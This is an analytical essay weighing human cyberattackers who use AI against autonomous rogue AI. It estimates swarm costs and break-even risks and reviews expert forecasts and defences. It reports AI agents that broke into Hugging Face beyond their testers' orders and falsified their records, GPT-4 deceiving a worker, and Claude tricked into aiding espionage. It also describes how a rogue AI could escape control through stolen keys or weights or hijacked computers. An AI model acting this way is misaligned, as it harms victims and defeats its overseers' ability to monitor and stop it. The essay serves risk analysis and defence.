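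Amodei's position at Anthropic is another good reason to check his forecast, though it isn't evidence that the forecast is wrong. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that all of the proposals in Amodei's essay would benefit Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Several of the forecast's critics also have interests of their own, because they sell security products.

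### What a swarm would cost to run

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute raised an objection that can be tested with numbers. An ordinary botnet costs its builder almost nothing to keep going, because the hijacked devices do the work and their owners pay for the electricity. A swarm of AI agents needs a model and the computing power to run it. If the model is commercial, the company that provides it can monitor the swarm and cut it off, and if it is open-weight, someone has to pay for the chips. In both cases, Lee told Sabin, defenders have "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

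AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than an average word. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million tokens a day, or about 208,000 an hour, which would cost around $75 at prices from the first half of 2026. That is $15 per million tokens. For a swarm as large as the one at OpenAI, the cost would be

1,200 × $75 = $90,000 a day.

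| Number of agents (assumed) | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | $90,000 | $33 million |
| 100,000 | $7.5 million | $2.7 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $75 million | $27 billion |

These figures are rough. They exclude the cost of the text that agents read, which can add a good deal to the total, and they are calculated as if every agent worked around the clock. A cheaper model could cut the cost severalfold, though it would probably be worse at hacking.

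Running 50,000 agents would cost $3.75 million a day, about 15,000 times as much as renting a botnet of the same size. In 2016, hackers offered to rent out 50,000 devices from a Mirai botnet for roughly $3,500 per two weeks, or $250 a day. If Amodei's scenario required an agent for every hijacked device, Lee's objection would be nearly decisive.

A swarm's agents could instead find the flaws and break in, then leave an ordinary malicious program on each device to wait for orders. Ricón thought this more realistic than an AI that copies itself all over the internet. A swarm of 1,200 agents might then control millions of devices for $90,000 a day. By comparison, 1,200 skilled hackers would cost $576,000 for an eight-hour day at $60 an hour, an invented rate.

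Large thefts bring in far more than this. The $22 million ransom in the Change Healthcare attack would pay for 1,200 agents for about eight months. The roughly $3.4 billion from the Binance theft that was still missing in late November would pay for 100,000 agents for about 15 months, if the thieves could spend it all. Cost is therefore a serious obstacle for an AI that has just escaped and has no money, but a minor one for North Korea or for an AI that has already carried out a large theft.

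### If the computing power is stolen

An attacker may not have to pay at all. In March 2026, someone stole METR's API key for an AI company's public models. METR (2026) explained in August that a researcher had put an app for managing agents on the internet, behind a login page. The researcher had used AI to write the app, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. The thief found the app and asked one of its agents for the key.

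Over the next three weeks the thief used about $600,000 worth of AI. METR did not notice because it often runs very large tests and had grown used to odd error messages. The developer had also given METR free access, so there was no bill to cause alarm and no spending limit on the key.

At $75 per agent per day, this one key could have kept about 380 agents running for the whole three weeks:

$600,000 ÷ 21 ÷ $75 ≈ 380.

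A smaller victim noticed sooner. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that three developers in Mexico were billed $82,000 for two days of use after somebody apparently stole their key to Google's models. That rate of spending would support nearly 550 agents. A swarm of 1,200 would need only two or three such keys at a time, but a swarm of 100,000 would need well over 200 keys like METR's and would have to keep replacing them.

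Stolen keys would let a rogue agent use a model without paying, but the model would still run on its developer's computers, and the developer can cancel a key as soon as someone reports it. Bollinger and colleagues consider the few companies that run the leading models the most reliable place to detect a rogue agent, because all its reasoning has to pass through them. However, the experts they interviewed warned that a rogue agent's requests are hard to tell apart from legitimate automated traffic. METR's experience supports this warning, because even though METR studies dangerous AI, it mistook the thief's activity for its own.

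To escape its developers' control, an AI would have to run an open-weight model, or a stolen copy of a leading one, on hijacked machines. The cameras and routers in a typical botnet can't hold a large model, which takes up hundreds of gigabytes, so the AI would need a data centre. Ricón concluded that an AI would have few places to run if a handful of big cloud companies had decent security.

People who reviewed Ricón's essay before he published it thought he was too confident. One pointed him to a simulation in which training a large model on chips in eight cities on three continents was only about 3.5 times slower than training it in one place. Others told him that engineers might shrink capable models enough to fit on ordinary machines. Ricón admitted that he could be wrong if a model ever became small enough to run on hacked devices without special chips. A good gaming computer can now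 run models that would have needed a data centre when he was writing. Agents on hijacked gaming computers would be beyond any developer's control, though they would be weaker hackers than agents running on the leading models.

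## Which threat is larger over the next few years, and which comes first?

An autonomous AI would need money, chips and somewhere to run. This makes it less likely to cause a disaster, but nobody knows how much less likely. It is easier to work out how likely such a disaster would have to be for autonomous AI to be the larger threat.

### A break-even calculation

Let H be the harm that human attackers do in a year, p the chance that an autonomous AI causes a disaster in any given year, and D the damage the disaster would do. The expected harm from autonomous AI is then p × D. It exceeds the harm from human attackers when

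p × D > H, which is the same as p > H ÷ D.

For H, take the $20.9 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2025. For D, take $300 billion, which is 30 times the White House's estimate for NotPetya and in line with Amodei's forecast of hundreds of billions. The break-even probability is

$20.9 billion ÷ $300 billion ≈ 7 percent a year,

or about 14 percent over two years. If the disaster did ten times as much damage, $3 trillion, the break-even probability would fall to 0.7 percent a year.

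Only the ratio of H to D matters, so an error in H counts for as much as an equally large error in D. The FBI's total is a poor match for D because it covers mainly American victims, while the $300 billion is worldwide damage. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) cites British government research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year, which is almost $20 billion according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). Britain therefore appears to lose nearly as much as America, though its economy is about an eighth of the size. The most likely explanation is that the British researchers allowed for unreported costs, whereas the FBI only adds up complaints.

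Britain produces about a thirtieth of the world's output. If every country lost the same share of its output as Britain does, H would be about $600 billion, and a $300 billion disaster would have to happen twice a year to match it. The $600 billion estimate is probably too high, since much of the world depends less on computers than Britain does. But worldwide losses are very likely well above $20.9 billion, so the break-even probability is above 7 percent.

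H also leaves out deaths. GovAI's estimate for epidemics implies a value of about $8.3 million per life. At that rate, counting the 5,582 people terrorists killed in 2025 would add more than $46 billion to H, over twice the FBI's total.

### Counting only the harm that AI adds

The full H is the right measure of the danger from human attackers, but a comparison of dangers *from AI* should exclude crimes that people would have committed without it.

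Nobody has measured how much harm AI adds. If AI accounts for a tenth of the FBI's total, or $2.1 billion, the break-even probability for a $300 billion disaster falls from 7 percent to 0.7 percent a year.

Orange's count of extortion attacks suggests a smaller share. If attacks continue at the rate of the first nine months, 2026 will end with about 3 percent more than the earlier trend would have produced. If AI caused that difference and had the same effect on all online crime, it would add only about $0.6 billion in losses. That estimate could easily be too low, because most of the losses the FBI reports come from fraud, and language models are good at the persuasion that fraud requires.

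| What H includes | H per year | Break-even p for a $300 billion disaster | Break-even p for a $3 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm AI adds, judging by the extortion trend | $0.6 billion | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Harm AI adds, if it is a tenth of FBI losses | $2.1 billion | 0.7% | 0.07% |
| All losses reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion | 7% | 0.7% |
| Worldwide losses at the British rate | $600 billion | Impossible (over 100%) | 20% |

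This measure is a little misleading because the less AI has helped criminals, the more easily autonomous AI ranks as the larger threat. If AI has hardly helped people who were trying to do damage, it may also be too weak to do much damage alone, so p should be lower too.

### People can cause disasters too

The formula treats human attackers as a steady cost, like shoplifting, but they also cause rare disasters that an ordinary year's losses leave out. Let q be the yearly chance that human attackers cause a disaster of size D. Autonomous AI is then the larger threat when

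p × D > H + q × D, which is the same as (p − q) × D > H.

Autonomous AI can be the larger threat only if p is greater than q, however large D is. With the losses the FBI reports and a $300 billion disaster, p would have to be 7 percentage points higher than q for autonomous AI to be the larger threat.

This makes q as important as p, and q is clearly not zero. Britain and the EU blamed the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. Constantin reports that Britain's NCSC believes 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded. Such a blackout would have cost far less than $300 billion, but it would have happened in winter, in a country that Russia was not at war with.

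### When the damage is extinction

Some people worry that autonomous AI could cause human extinction. At $8.3 million per life, the death of everyone alive would be a loss of about $68 quadrillion. The break-even annual probability would be roughly one in three million using the FBI's $20.9 billion for H, or about one in 110,000 using the $600 billion estimate.

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, p, range from practically zero to several percent. These estimates differ so much that a thirtyfold change in H hardly matters, and the answer depends almost wholly on p. Counting the future generations who would never be born makes D larger, but the threshold is already so low that this changes few people's answers.

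However, nobody can estimate p to within one in three million. Someone who considers an AI takeover absurd can't tell whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion, although AI would rank as the larger threat in the first case and ransomware in the second. Almost any extinction story with a nonzero chance could outrank ransomware by this method. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger gets Pascal's wallet by promising him an astronomical reward. Expected harm is therefore a useful guide to extinction only if some evidence supports the value of p.

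The calculation should also include the chance that people cause extinction, for instance with an engineered virus. When D is this large, H becomes negligible and the comparison is between p and q.

Hardly anyone expects extinction by the end of 2028, but an AI could conceivably escape by then and do its worst damage years later. Whether that counts as a near-term threat depends on whether the disaster is dated from when people can no longer stop it or from when they die.

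### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from 272 AI experts that bear on both p and q. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts completed three rounds in late 2025, and the results were published in June 2026.

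The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts rated the harm only for those they knew well. They estimated how likely each risk was to cause five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), by late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something hard to price, such as democracy. The experts answered once assuming that governments and companies would do nothing new about AI risks, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures.

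| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030, nothing new done | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities, whatever the cause of the harm | 21.5% | 12% |

The experts therefore ranked human attackers a little above misaligned AI. But the 95 percent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1 to 27.5 percent, includes the 17 percent for misaligned AI, and the groups who rated the two risks only partly overlapped. The experts' concerns were also widely spread. When asked to name their top three out of the 24 risks, 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk, but 23.5 percent included the concentration of power.

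The third row of the table makes the ranking less certain. It covers AI systems with abilities such as hacking, deception and copying themselves. These systems could do harm through criminal use, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this row overlaps with the weapons category. The 21.5 percent can't be divided between human attackers and autonomous AI, and if most of the experts were picturing an AI out of control, the ranking might reverse.

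For the break-even calculation, the five-year figures have to become yearly ones. A 17 percent chance over five years is about 3.7 percent a year, and 21 percent is about 4.6 percent a year. With a $300 billion disaster, the expected harm from misaligned AI would be

0.037 × $300 billion ≈ $11 billion a year,

or about half of the FBI's total. With a $3 trillion disaster it would be about $110 billion, well above the FBI's total, but the human side would rise to about $140 billion from disasters alone. So on the experts' own numbers human attackers are the larger threat in both cases.

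These probabilities are probably too high, though the order of the risks is more credible than the percentages. The experts gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks, including false information. When people have to divide their expectations among five categories, many will put a few percent in the last one out of caution. The forecasters in the Active Site survey put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.2 percent, less than a twentieth of the 4.6 percent here. Part of that gap is justified, because $100 billion in losses is much easier to reach than 100,000 deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as a summary of what experts believe, not as tested frequencies.

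The experts also answered before the summer of 2026. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, which should raise estimates for misaligned AI, and criminals have begun to run swarms, which should raise estimates for misuse.

### A forecasting tournament with the opposite ranking

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, estimated threats to humanity. They gave separate figures for AI and for engineered germs:

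| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Experts on that threat | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered germs | 1% | 0.01% |

Both groups ranked AI above the germs, and the superforecasters' estimate for AI was nearly 40 times as high. The figures don't match p and q exactly, because "caused by AI" also covers cases where someone told the AI to attack. Still, people can rank human attackers first for the next few years and AI first for the century without contradicting themselves.

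The tournament's estimates for shorter periods were very small. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for a catastrophe by 2030, defined as about 800 million deaths. If each life is again valued at $8.3 million and the harm is spread over eight years, the expected harm is about $80 billion a year at the bottom of the range and nearly $3 trillion at the top. The higher figure exceeds every estimate of H above, while the lower one is more than the FBI's figure for losses but well below the $600 billion estimate. As with extinction, which threat is larger depends on the choice of p, and the estimates of p differ by a factor of 35.

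### Which comes first?

Attacks by people using AI agents came first. Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither human attackers nor autonomous AI has yet caused a disaster that clearly depended on AI.

There is a fairly good reason to think an autonomous AI could cause a disaster before human attackers do. A developer's own agents run on a new model before anyone outside the company can use it. The prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was unreleased and had its hacking filters switched off, whereas the hackers in Anthropic's September report were using the company's less capable models. An AI inside a laboratory will probably have the skill a disaster requires some months before criminals can use a model that capable, unless they steal it.

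However, hostile states and criminals will use a new ability to do harm almost as soon as they get it, while an AI with the same ability does harm only if something goes wrong. The AI's head start of a few months would matter little if serious failures happened once a decade, but OpenAI and Anthropic each had several in 2026.

Official forecasts are mainly about human attackers. Britain's intelligence analysts use fixed probability ranges for the terms in their forecasts. "Unlikely" means a chance of about 25 to 35 percent, "realistic possibility" 40 to 50 percent, "likely" 55 to 75 percent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 percent, and "almost certain" at least 95 percent.

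In its latest annual review, published on 3 November 2026, the NCSC says it is highly likely that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations, Constantin reports. Horne, the agency's head, has also warned that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI.

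These forecasts are confident but modest. The first doesn't specify how much damage will occur, so a single ransomware attack with AI-powered malware would fulfil it, even if engineers contained the attack the same day. The NCSC already handles more than 200 incidents a year affecting infrastructure and its suppliers, so one such attack within two years would be no surprise.

The review also predicts that AI will mostly strengthen existing methods. It found that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: attackers exploited a program exposed to the internet, sent phishing emails, misused a valid account or exploited a remote service.

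Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, has explained why attackers may benefit from AI sooner than defenders. An attacker's program either works or doesn't, so an AI can try things until one succeeds. Defenders often have no such test, and a mistaken fix can shut down the system they are protecting, so someone has to approve each step, as Alexander Martin reports. The argument applies to any attacker that can learn by trial and error, so an autonomous AI would have the same advantage as a human gang.

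### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about the leading AI models, saying that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". That statement is about how quickly plans go stale and gives no date for an attack. Anthropic had already disclosed an AI-powered attack in November 2025, although the headline of Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) suggests that such attacks had not yet begun.

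Three months later, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but Martin reports that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. This is slight evidence against the more alarming reading of the warning. But three months is a short time, and Google's fully automated attack came to light in November. The following month, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned again that "unrelenting" progress in the leading models was changing the risk for every organisation.

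### Do the agencies consider AI acting alone?

The British forecasts are all about attacks that people direct. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. This comes closest to a forecast about autonomous AI, but it concerns how much work hackers can hand over to AI, and it assumes they still choose the target. Constantin and ABC News report judgments from the 2026 review, which are also about criminals and states.

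The Five Eyes sentence about outdated assumptions could equally apply to an AI acting alone. Computer Weekly connects the warning to fears that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may soon catch up with American AI. The agencies issued it about three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, when few people outside the AI companies had reason to expect one.

| Forecast | Prediction | Stated likelihood | Attacker in the forecast |
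|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | AI makes cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging within two years | Almost certain (at least 95%) | People |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely (25 to 35%) | People |
| Five Eyes, June 2026 | Assumptions about cyber risk may go out of date in months | None | Mainly hostile states |
| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm may be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | None | AI itself |
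| NCSC, November 2026 | Ransomware attack on critical infrastructure with AI-powered malware by 2028 | Highly likely (80 to 90%) | People |

The agencies' forecasts are good evidence that human attackers will use AI heavily by 2028, but they do not settle the value of p. The agencies' main job is to track spies and criminals, so the lack of a forecast for autonomous AI is not evidence that the threat is small.

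### How good have the forecasts been?

Attacks increased, as the NCSC forecast in January 2024. But extortion had already been growing by about a third a year, so an increase was easy to predict. The point of the forecast was that AI would cause the increase, which is still hard to establish.

The May 2025 assessment is more interesting because some of its claims could be proved wrong. Its predictions about attack methods have held up well. The NCSC expected AI to improve familiar techniques rather than create new ones, and most of the attacks since then have relied on stolen passwords and unpatched flaws. It also expected AI to shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on it, and the exploit_agent system was built to shorten that time.

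The forecast about fully automated attacks was less accurate. Six months later, people intervened only four to six times per intrusion in the Chinese campaign. In November 2026, Google reported an attack that AI had run from start to finish. The NCSC could argue that exploit_agent was too crude to count as advanced, since it made no effort to hide and attacked flaws that already had patches. That argument would be harder to make about the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents gained administrator access without human direction.

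This doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because an event with a 30 percent chance happens fairly often. But one of the clearest examples of what the NCSC considered unlikely came from a kind of attacker its assessment had left out. The agency did warn in the same document that technical surprise was likely.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI more broadly in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

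Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but it had solved 94 percent by September.

Todd scored forecasts for a period in which AI progress sped up, so almost anyone who extended the earlier trend would look too cautious. The same people may not be too cautious about 2028. But the result is a reason to distrust superforecasters' low estimates of p if those estimates assume that AI will remain too weak to do serious damage. It also suggests treating Amodei's 6 to 12 months as a little early, since he runs an AI company, rather than dismissing it.

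Forecasts of the harm AI does, by contrast, have sometimes been too high. Most of the forecasters surveyed about the Active Site trial expected far more of the novices with AI to succeed than did. The rise in attacks that many people expected after the Five Eyes warning had not appeared by September. In both cases, people overestimated how quickly AI's abilities would lead to results in the physical world or in crime statistics, even while others underestimated the abilities themselves. Todd's scoring is therefore a reason to expect AI to be more capable than forecast, but not to raise every estimate of harm by the same proportion.

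### Which threat do these errors affect?

Misjudging AI's abilities affects forecasts of everyday crime least. Suppose again that AI accounts for a tenth of the losses reported to the FBI, and that it turns out to be twice as useful to criminals as forecasters thought. Losses would rise by about 10 percent, from $20.9 billion to about $23 billion, because people would have committed most of the crimes without AI.

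The effect on p could be far greater. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AI a 5 percent chance of becoming able to cause a $300 billion disaster within a year, and a 10 percent chance of actually causing one if it can. Then

p = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5 percent.

If the chance that AI becomes able to do it is 50 percent, p rises tenfold to 5 percent. That is still below the 7 percent at which expected losses from autonomous AI would exceed those the FBI reports, but it is close enough that which threat is larger depends on the second number, the chance that a capable AI goes badly wrong. Todd's scoring has little bearing on that number. A model that is better at mathematics might be more dangerous, or it might be better at understanding what people want from it.

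The chance of a disaster caused by people, q, would rise too. Lack of ability holds back a terrorist who wants to start an epidemic but can't grow the virus, or a small state that wants to shut down a rival's power grid. If AI gives these attackers the ability sooner than expected, they already have a motive, whereas an autonomous AI would still have to acquire one or cause the damage by accident. Faster progress is therefore a strong reason to worry more about rare disasters of both kinds, but a weaker reason to rank autonomous AI above human attackers.

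## Can the two threats be separated, and do the same defences work against both?

People and autonomous AI could cause a disaster together, although comparing p with q treats them as separate causes. For example, a thief could run a stolen model without safeguards, an attacker could launch AI agents that go beyond their instructions, or an AI could get criminals to work for it.

### Mixed cases

A developer can block dangerous requests, watch for abuse and shut a model down only while nobody else has its weights. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that someone who stole the weights would have the same methods as the designers for changing how the model behaves. Very little extra training can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Theft would also make an autonomous attack more likely, because the thieves would probably not check the model for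 signs of misalignment and the developer could no longer shut it down.

No leading AI company seems to have publicly confirmed such a theft. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since good spies leave few traces and companies don't like to admit break-ins. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal leading American AI. But a rival can steal AI without taking the weights, by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers (distillation).

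The nearest well-known case is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. In early 2023 Meta gave the model's weights to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on an internet forum. LLaMA was too weak to do much harm, but Meta could not get the weights back. Attackers who can make do with a weaker model can now download an open-weight one instead of stealing one. A theft would mainly gain attackers whatever lead the best private models have over open ones.

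Agents have certainly exceeded testers' orders, as they did at Hugging Face. There seems to be no well-documented case of a criminal's agents doing the same, but one would be hard to establish because the victim sees the break-in and not the orders behind it. The attackers Anthropic caught often gave their agents only a general goal, which sets few limits for an agent to exceed. Since agents overstep their instructions in routine office work, some criminals' agents very probably do too. Much simpler programs have also gone beyond their makers' plans. Stuxnet, for example, spread to computers far from the Iranian centrifuges it was meant to damage.

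There is the least evidence for an AI recruiting criminals for a purpose of its own. When GPT-4 deceived a hired worker into solving a test for it, researchers had set the goal and the worker was innocent. Chatbots have also encouraged people who were already planning crimes. Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, had told a chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen, and it had replied approvingly. But the plan was Chail's own and served no purpose of the chatbot's.

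People can recruit criminals remotely. In 2024, Russia's Wagner group used the messaging app Telegram to recruit a young British man, who arranged for others to burn down a London warehouse holding supplies for Ukraine. Recruits like these never meet their employer and may not know who it is. An AI could take the employer's place if it had money and its developer didn't notice.

### Ngo's case for dropping the distinction

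In his short talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed that people stop dividing AI risks into misuse and misalignment. When AI was only a tool, a person using it to do harm was clearly different from an AI deciding to do harm. But people will misuse an agent mainly by sending it off to act on its own, and Ngo argues that the attack will then look much the same as one that the AI began, "except for the very first bit".

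He thinks the two also pose similar technical problems:

| Problem in misalignment | Problem in misuse | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that an AI is misbehaving | Noticing that a user is misbehaving | Both need a system that monitors what users and the AI do |
| An AI hides its aims until it sees a chance to act | Someone has planted a backdoor, a secret input that changes the AI's behaviour | Testers have to find the rare input that sets the behaviour off |
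| AIs pass hidden messages to each other | A person "jailbreaks" an AI by wording a request to get past its safeguards | An input leads an AI to do something it should refuse |

Ngo also argues that, for government policy, who the people are often matters more than whether they or the AI started the trouble. If the danger is terrorists with biological weapons, releasing open-weight models looks reckless. If it is a state's weapons laboratory, the state will have AI anyway, and open models might help everyone else defend themselves. The threat from misaligned AI varies just as much. A misaligned model on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different problem from one that a major army uses throughout its forces.

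Ngo would replace the distinction with the idea of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately. Defenders usually wouldn't need to know whether the humans or the AIs were in charge.

The idea fits the mixed cases, particularly an AI that hires criminals, but it leaves out most of the harm described so far. The agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test, and ransomware gangs want money. Neither was trying to seize power. Ngo was thinking of larger dangers than a break-in at one company.

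The best case for keeping the distinction is that preventing the next attack depends on who or what started the last one. If a person ordered the attack, arresting that person may help. If nobody did, the same model may attack again while doing another task until its developer retrains it or takes it out of use. A search for a criminal gang would not have stopped OpenAI's agents. They broke into more of OpenAI's own systems six days after Hugging Face had removed them from its systems, because nobody had yet worked out that they were the intruders.

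The distinction also lets us see when a measure reduces one danger but increases the other. Someone who counts only coalitions could miss that a new training method makes rebellion less likely but theft easier.

Ngo's argument is therefore strongest for people trying to stop an attack in progress, who have to cut off the intruder whoever sent it. It is weaker for people who train models, write laws or decide whom to prosecute.

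### Sorting the defences

Some defences work against both threats because they protect the target. Once a company has fixed a flaw in its software, neither a criminal nor an AI agent can use it. Strong login checks also stop both, since both human hackers and OpenAI's agents got into systems with other people's passwords. A physical security key helps because it won't work on a fake website, so a deceptive email can't capture the login. Identity checks at banks and cloud companies hinder an AI even more than a person.

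Gene-synthesis screening applies the same principle to biology. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works whether a terrorist or an AI placed the order. However, researchers led by Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software still missed about 3 percent of the designs most likely to work.

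Backups limit the damage after other defences fail, whether a gang has encrypted the files or an AI agent has deleted them by mistake. They have to be somewhere the intruder can't reach. When the NotPetya malware hit the shipping line Maersk in 2017, it wiped nearly every copy of the data that controlled access to the company's network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had knocked the computer holding it offline.

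Prosecution, sanctions and deterrence work only on those who have something to lose and whom investigators can identify. Adam Segal writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* that French authorities have attributed an attack on hundreds of supermarket refrigerators to Iran. European governments can put pressure on Iran, but they could not deter an AI in the same way if it had carried out the attack without orders. They could still fine the company that ran the AI or prosecute anyone who had helped it. Laws aimed at people can therefore make a rogue AI less likely by making its developer more careful.

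Training and testing a model to behave as intended mainly reduces the danger from autonomous AI. It doesn't help against a gang whose model does what the gang wants. An important exception is training a model to refuse harmful requests, which works against human attackers for as long as they can't undo the training.

| Defence | Works mainly against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software | Both | Intruders with a valid password |
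| Strong identity checks | Both | An agent or employee who already has access |
| Gene-synthesis screening | Both | States that make their own DNA |
| Backups | Both | Theft of data |
| Prosecution, sanctions, deterrence | People | Attackers whom nobody can identify or reach |
| Training and testing AI to behave as intended | Autonomous AI | An obedient model with a malicious owner |

Most of the defences in the first group also predate AI.

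### Is ordinary security enough to manage AI agents?

Several of the security professionals Johnson interviewed for the news site CyberScoop think established security practices can largely control AI agents. They see the break-ins of summer 2026 as failures to use known methods, such as monitoring agents and limiting their permissions. They also criticise the absence of federal oversight and of truly independent review. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade calls it "magical thinking" to argue that AI can hack everything, therefore controls everything, and therefore kills everyone.

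Johnson contrasts this with a warning from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety. Coxon told CBS News that people could not unplug a leading model once it was in use, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. The professionals have the stronger argument for now, because the largest models need a data centre to run.

They are also largely right about the summer's incidents. Anthropic's test runs would have harmed nobody if the company had cut off their internet access, as it thought it had, and isolating a test in this way is routine security work.

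But limiting an agent's permissions works only for an agent that the defender runs. A hospital can restrict its own scheduling agent, but not the agents of a ransomware gang, which will give them every permission it can. Against those agents, the hospital has to rely on the defences in the first group. These would work if everyone used them, but many organisations have neglected them for decades.

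The professionals' view is also of little use when an agent needs wide access to do its job. A company that lets an agent repair its servers has to let it change them, and a mistaken change may look like an ordinary repair. Tight controls also slow an agent down, so businesses will be tempted to loosen them. Monitoring is harder still if the agent falsifies its records, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Better training would reduce these problems at their source, but it may also have a drawback.

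### An obedient AI can have a bad master

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that making AI obey its owners reduces the risk of rebellion but increases the risk of misuse. They are writing about future AI that is better than people at virtually every intellectual task, which they call AGI, though they think a milder form of the trade-off may already exist. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

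1. An AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
2. If its goals differed from people's, it would have a reason to seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal.
3. If it did whatever its operators wanted, the operators would have that power instead, and some of them might abuse it.
4. Carrying out a long plan to misuse an AGI requires one that reliably does as its operators want.
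5. So, other things being equal, better alignment makes a takeover by AI less likely and a catastrophe caused by its owners more likely.

Premise 2 is the most disputed. One objection is that a moderate amount of power may serve most goals as well as an extreme amount, particularly since trying to overthrow humanity has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these downsides would be small for a far superior AI, and that some goals, such as "maximise pleasure", have no natural limit, unlike "have fun tonight".

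Another objection is that an AI may not pursue any single goal consistently, because training might give it habits that compete with each other in different situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that such an AI could still plan, because planning is so useful, and that some of its habits might involve seeking power. They claim only that the danger is credible. Their replies support that claim but don't show that the danger is likely.

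Premise 3 depends on whom the AI obeys. An AI that took everyone's interests into account would not help one person to subjugate the rest, so alignment doesn't have to increase misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this in principle, but argue that in practice whoever controls the model can retrain it to serve narrower interests, using the same methods that made it safe. They cite Anthropic researchers who acknowledged in 2022 that one of their training methods also made it easier to train harmful systems.

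The espionage campaign of 2025 is a small example of the trade-off. Claude's honesty and obedience made it more useful to the Chinese hackers, and a more honest Claude would have saved them the time they spent checking its false reports. But Anthropic had also trained it to refuse criminals, so they had to trick it into helping.

Companies try to train all these qualities together, so the balance depends on which of them an attacker can remove. An attacker using a company's own service has to trick the model into dropping its refusals, while one with stolen or open weights can train the refusals away and keep most of the model's skill and reliability. The trade-off is therefore much worse for open-weight models.

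A trade-off doesn't mean that alignment is a bad bargain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better training cuts the yearly chance of a disaster caused by autonomous AI from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, and raises the chance of an equally bad one caused by people from 1 percent to 1.5 percent. The total falls from

2 + 1 = 3 percent to 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 percent.

The training is worth doing if p falls by more than q rises. If q rose to 3 percent instead, the training would do more harm than good, and only someone who estimated p and q separately would notice.

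Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest several technical ways to reduce one threat without increasing the other. Developers could give an AI limited goals, so that it has less reason to seek power even if it is somewhat misaligned. They could build systems that follow simple habits and don't plan, though these would be less useful. They could also make a model's good behaviour robust to unusual requests and deliberate tricks. This last approach looks the most promising for the near term, because it would directly reduce misuse without making the model more obedient to its user.

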